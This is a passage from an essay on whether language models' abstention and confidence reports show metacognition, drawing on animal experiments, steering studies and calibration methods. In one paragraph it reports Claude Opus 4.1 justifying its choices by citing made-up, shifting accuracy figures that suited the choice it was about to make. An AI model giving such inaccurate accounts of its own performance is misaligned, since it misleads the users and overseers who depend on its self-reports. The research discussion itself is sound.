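r + αv,

where α sets the size and direction of the change. Gemma normally abstained on 28.2% of these questions. The strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

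They regard this as direct causal evidence that confidence drives abstention. But they chose the 50 trials by ranking trials on how far the probability of the best answer exceeded the probability of abstaining, so v may just represent "answer rather than abstain". Adding it would then reduce abstentions whether or not it was related to accuracy. They also attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence, but their measure of that shift includes the probability of the abstain option. The experiment shows that researchers can find and alter an internal state that controls abstention, but not that this state is an estimate of accuracy.

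In another part of the study, each model read its own earlier answer and rated how likely it was to be correct. These ratings helped predict abstentions even after the researchers controlled for token probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues consider this consistent with a second-order signal, though they don't think it proves one. The ratings could still be first-order, since "Option 3 is probably right" is a judgement about option 3, even if the model chose it.

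### Deciding after the answer or before the question

When a model answers first and then decides whether to abstain, abstaining no longer competes with the possible answers, and the same is true of monkeys. Kumaran (2026) based such a test on the experiments in which rats waited for water, and reported it in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. The test used eight models, including newer ones such as Google's Gemma 4 and a preview of Gemini Flash 3. Four of the eight wrote out their reasoning before answering.

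1. The model answered a question.
2. It rated its confidence in the answer, without knowing that it would later have a chance to withdraw it.
3. It saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know".

Every model withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones on every set of questions, by about 3 to 26 percentage points.

The ratings, however, predicted what the model would do better than they predicted whether it was right. Kumaran measured this with AUROC. For correctness, this score is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for the model's decision than for correctness. Ratings based on token probabilities showed no such gap on average.

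A model that reports its actual chance of being right can also produce this gap. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half of its answers and a 60% chance on the other half, reports exactly these chances, and withdraws all the 60% answers. Its reports predict its withdrawals perfectly, with a score of 1, but they score only 0.70 for predicting correctness, because some of the 90% answers are wrong and most of the 60% answers are right.

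Kumaran deals with this problem by removing the part of the ratings that token probabilities could explain. In the four models that didn't write out their reasoning, the remainder still predicted the decision, with a median score of 0.64, but its score for predicting correctness was 0.49. Kumaran concludes that a model's stated confidence mainly reflects its readiness to commit to an answer.

This is a convincing warning to users, but the ratings could still be estimates of accuracy. A model that wrongly treated some answers as reliable would rate them highly and keep them, so its ratings would also predict its decisions better than they predicted its accuracy. The monkeys that bet high on black drawings made this kind of mistake. Kumaran accepts that a badly calibrated estimate can still count as confidence.

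The internal recordings are more informative. Just after Gemma 4 answered, and before it was offered the chance to withdraw its answer, a simple decoder could predict from its internal activity whether it would do so, with a score of 0.94. The score for predicting whether the answer was right was only 0.66. Just after the question and before the answer, these scores were 0.68 and 0.53, so most of the signal appeared once there was an answer to evaluate. A readiness to stand by an answer fits Carruthers's account quite well, because it is an attitude to an action. But the signal could also be the model's representation of its own confidence.

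Letting models withdraw answers after giving them creates another problem when they write out their reasoning, because they can reread it. Models in Kumaran's experiment could do this when they rated and reviewed their answers. A model can use any false starts or changes of mind in the text as public cues, as Natua might have used its own hesitation. To measure the effect of these cues, researchers could give the same text to a different model and ask it which answers to withdraw. Only the first model's advantage over the second would point to private information.

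Having models choose before they see the question would rule out other explanations. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) has models keep or withdraw their answers and bet on them. In one task, they choose in advance whether to answer, ask for a hint or decline. But the sample item for that task shows the question along with the choice, so a model can start working out the answer before choosing.

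An experimenter could instead name only the subject, such as a particular scientific award, and ask whether the model wants a question about it. Without a question, the model would have no competing answers. It could still rely on how famous the award is, so the test would have to include equally obscure awards, some of which the model knows well and others badly. Success would show that the model has information about what it can recall, though this information might be a first-order judgement that questions about this award are easy.

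### Where the comparison with animals breaks down

Language models, unlike animals, can easily express uncertainty in words, because they learned from text in which people often discuss whether they know something. Their choices to opt out may also imitate people. A model could decline a question about the exact date of a minor event because people usually don't know such dates.

Claude Opus 4.1's explanations of its choices are very weak evidence of why it passed or answered. When Ackerman's instructions allowed it to write more than a letter, it sometimes cited its accuracy on the first 50 questions, though it had never seen those answers scored. It gave the figure as 22% in one explanation, 64% in another and 36% in a third, and the figure often suited the choice it was about to make.

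Bets can have a similar problem. *MIRROR* also lets a model bet from 1 to 10 points on its answer, winning them if it is right and losing them if it is wrong. If p is the probability that the answer is right, a bet of b points earns b(2p − 1) on average. To maximise its score, a model should therefore bet 10 when p is above 50% and 1 when it is below. A model that bets 6 because it is about 60% sure is instead using the bet as people use a confidence scale. The pattern of its bets could therefore show whether a model is appraising payoffs or reporting confidence as people do.

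Researchers also know only part of a model's training history, because companies rarely publish everything they trained it on, whereas an experimenter can record every reward a rat receives in the laboratory. But researchers can train copies of the same model differently and compare them. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) describes training models to predict their own accuracy. Researchers could test the effect of past rewards by rewarding one copy for abstaining on history questions and another for abstaining on chemistry questions. If each copy then abstained mainly on the subject where abstaining had been rewarded, even when it knew the answers, past rewards would be the best explanation.

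Researchers can read and alter a model's internal states, which is the biggest advantage of testing models. For instance, they could damage a model's knowledge of a subject without changing the questions. If the damage only spread the model's probabilities more evenly across the answers, response competition would make it abstain more. The informative test would use damage that makes the model wrong more often but leaves its probabilities just as concentrated on one answer. If the model then abstained more without any feedback, it would have to be using other information about its own reliability. This is like testing a monkey after weakening its memory with a drug, but researchers have much better control over what changes in a model.

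Access to a model's internal states isn't enough to determine what they represent. In the experiment with Gemma 3, researchers knew exactly which numbers they had added, but it was still unclear whether those numbers represented "I am confident", "this answer is right" or "don't abstain".

### What follows about sentience

A model can abstain on the right questions because its probabilities are spread evenly across the possible answers, without feeling unsure. Such abstention therefore doesn't show that the model represents itself, and it is even weaker evidence of sentience, the capacity to have experiences such as pain or pleasure.

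A first-order explanation shows that a model could have passed the test without self-representation or sentience, but not that it lacks them. A model might represent its own uncertainty and still fail the Delegate Game because its training has made it reluctant to delegate. Sentience also may not depend on self-representation. In Carruthers's account, a monkey feels bad about a risky option without thinking about its own mind. There is no comparable reason to attribute feelings to a model that estimates a score, but the lack of self-representation alone wouldn't rule them out.

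Because behaviour is so ambiguous, some researchers assess AI systems using lists of indicators drawn from theories of consciousness. *How to Tell Whether an AI Is Conscious* (Simon and Long, 2023) summarises an influential report that takes this approach, by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and 17 others. One of the report's indicators, HOT-3, involves metacognition. It comes from higher-order theories, which hold that a mental state is conscious only if the system represents itself as being in that state.

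To satisfy HOT-3, a system must have a general way of forming beliefs and choosing actions, and it must tend strongly to update its beliefs in response to metacognitive monitoring. Abstaining on hard questions falls well short of this, because a model that passes a question to a teammate hasn't updated any belief.

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues tested HOT-3 more directly. They gave models conflicting information, such as an encyclopedia's supposed claim that the capital of France is New York, and measured how strongly the models' internal activity represented "Paris" and "New York". The models then saw examples labelled with these measurements and had to predict the measurement in new cases. They often did better than chance, and their predictions changed when the researchers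 amplified one of the two beliefs.

This comes closer to self-monitoring than an opt-out does, because the models have to predict an internal state. The text stayed the same during the amplification, so the models can't have relied on it alone. But amplifying "New York" may have made New York seem a better answer, and the models could have based their predictions on that. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues call the evidence for monitoring "supportive" and stress that they are not evaluating consciousness.

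*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) gives a more recent list of features that several theories share. The list includes metacognition, described as higher-order processes that monitor, model, understand and control lower-level ones. A mechanism that abstains when no answer is strong enough might count as monitoring and control, but it doesn't model or understand anything about the lower-level process. Whether a system has this indicator therefore depends partly on the definition of metacognition, as it does for monkeys. Research on language models uses the word even less consistently. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, found that researchers often use it for any case in which a model reviews and revises its own output.

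*Sentient AI in robots and agents* recommends that researchers treat no indicator as sufficient and not treat the absence of a single controversial one as decisive disproof. How much an indicator should count is a further question. A commentary, *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness*, puts it in terms of probability. If C means that an artificial system is conscious and I that it has the indicator, then

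P(C | I) / P(not C | I) = [P(C) / P(not C)] × [P(I | C) / P(I | not C)].

Suppose someone starts with a 10% credence that a model is conscious. If 95% of conscious systems and 90% of non-conscious systems would abstain well, seeing the model abstain well raises that credence to only about 10.5%. If only 10% of non-conscious systems would do so, it rises to about 51%.

First-order explanations affect the last term in this equation. They give us reason to expect good abstention from systems that aren't conscious, so good abstention should change our credence very little. The commentary objects that nobody can check such figures for artificial systems, because that would require cases in which we know both whether the indicator is present and whether the system is conscious. Metarepresentation would be stronger evidence than abstention for someone who accepts a higher-order theory, but much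 less so for someone who doesn't.

### Building calibrated systems without a self-model

Engineers can build systems that decline the right questions without settling whether those systems represent their own minds. Fleming gives an early example in Scientific American's *Can Animals or Computers Have Metacognition?* (2014). IBM's computer Watson, which beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, calculated a confidence rating for its answers and used it to decide whether to press the buzzer.

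A system is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Language models are often overconfident, and Kumaran and colleagues corrected this with a standard method called temperature scaling. It divides the model's raw scores by a single number, τ, before turning them into probabilities:

softmax(z / τ).

For GPT-4o, the best value of τ was 4.1. If the model gives one answer a probability of 97% and each of the other three 1%, the correction lowers the first answer's probability to about 50%. With this correction, GPT-4o's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of about 5 percentage points. The correction uses only this one number, which the researchers fitted outside the model, so GPT-4o didn't need to learn anything about itself.

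Calibration isn't enough for good abstention. A model that is right 64% of the time and reports 64% confidence in every answer is well calibrated, but its confidence can't help it choose which questions to decline. Temperature scaling can't improve how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. That requires a better signal, which can come from outside the model. Liu and colleagues describe work in which a separate program read a model's internal activity and improved the model's decisions about when to use tools.

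*Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) seems to point the other way. It describes artificial agents with a self-model, a component that represents the agent's internal state a second time. The experiment removed this component to test whether the agents would judge their accuracy less well while still performing the task, and the paper reports that their calibration did depend on it. This shows how those agents produced their confidence, but other systems may not need a self-model to do so. If a system can produce a confidence rating only by using a particular component, removing that component will harm the rating, whatever the component represents.

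A self-model might be more useful when a system's reliability changes. A correction fitted on one set of questions may fail on another, or after a company updates the model. A system that tracked its own reliability might detect the change and adjust, but engineers could also refit the correction using new test results. This external check has the advantage of not depending on the model's estimate of its own reliability.

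Developers also have to choose which confidence signal to use. Among the models Kumaran tested, token probabilities separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did when the models answered directly. When models wrote out their reasoning, stated confidence did better in four of the seven comparisons, perhaps because the reasoning had already resolved much of the uncertainty before the final answer.

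Whichever signal they choose, developers should include forced trials, as the animal researchers did, by making the model answer a sample of the questions it declined. A model can have high accuracy on the questions it accepts and still decline many it would have answered correctly, as GPT-4o seems to have done.
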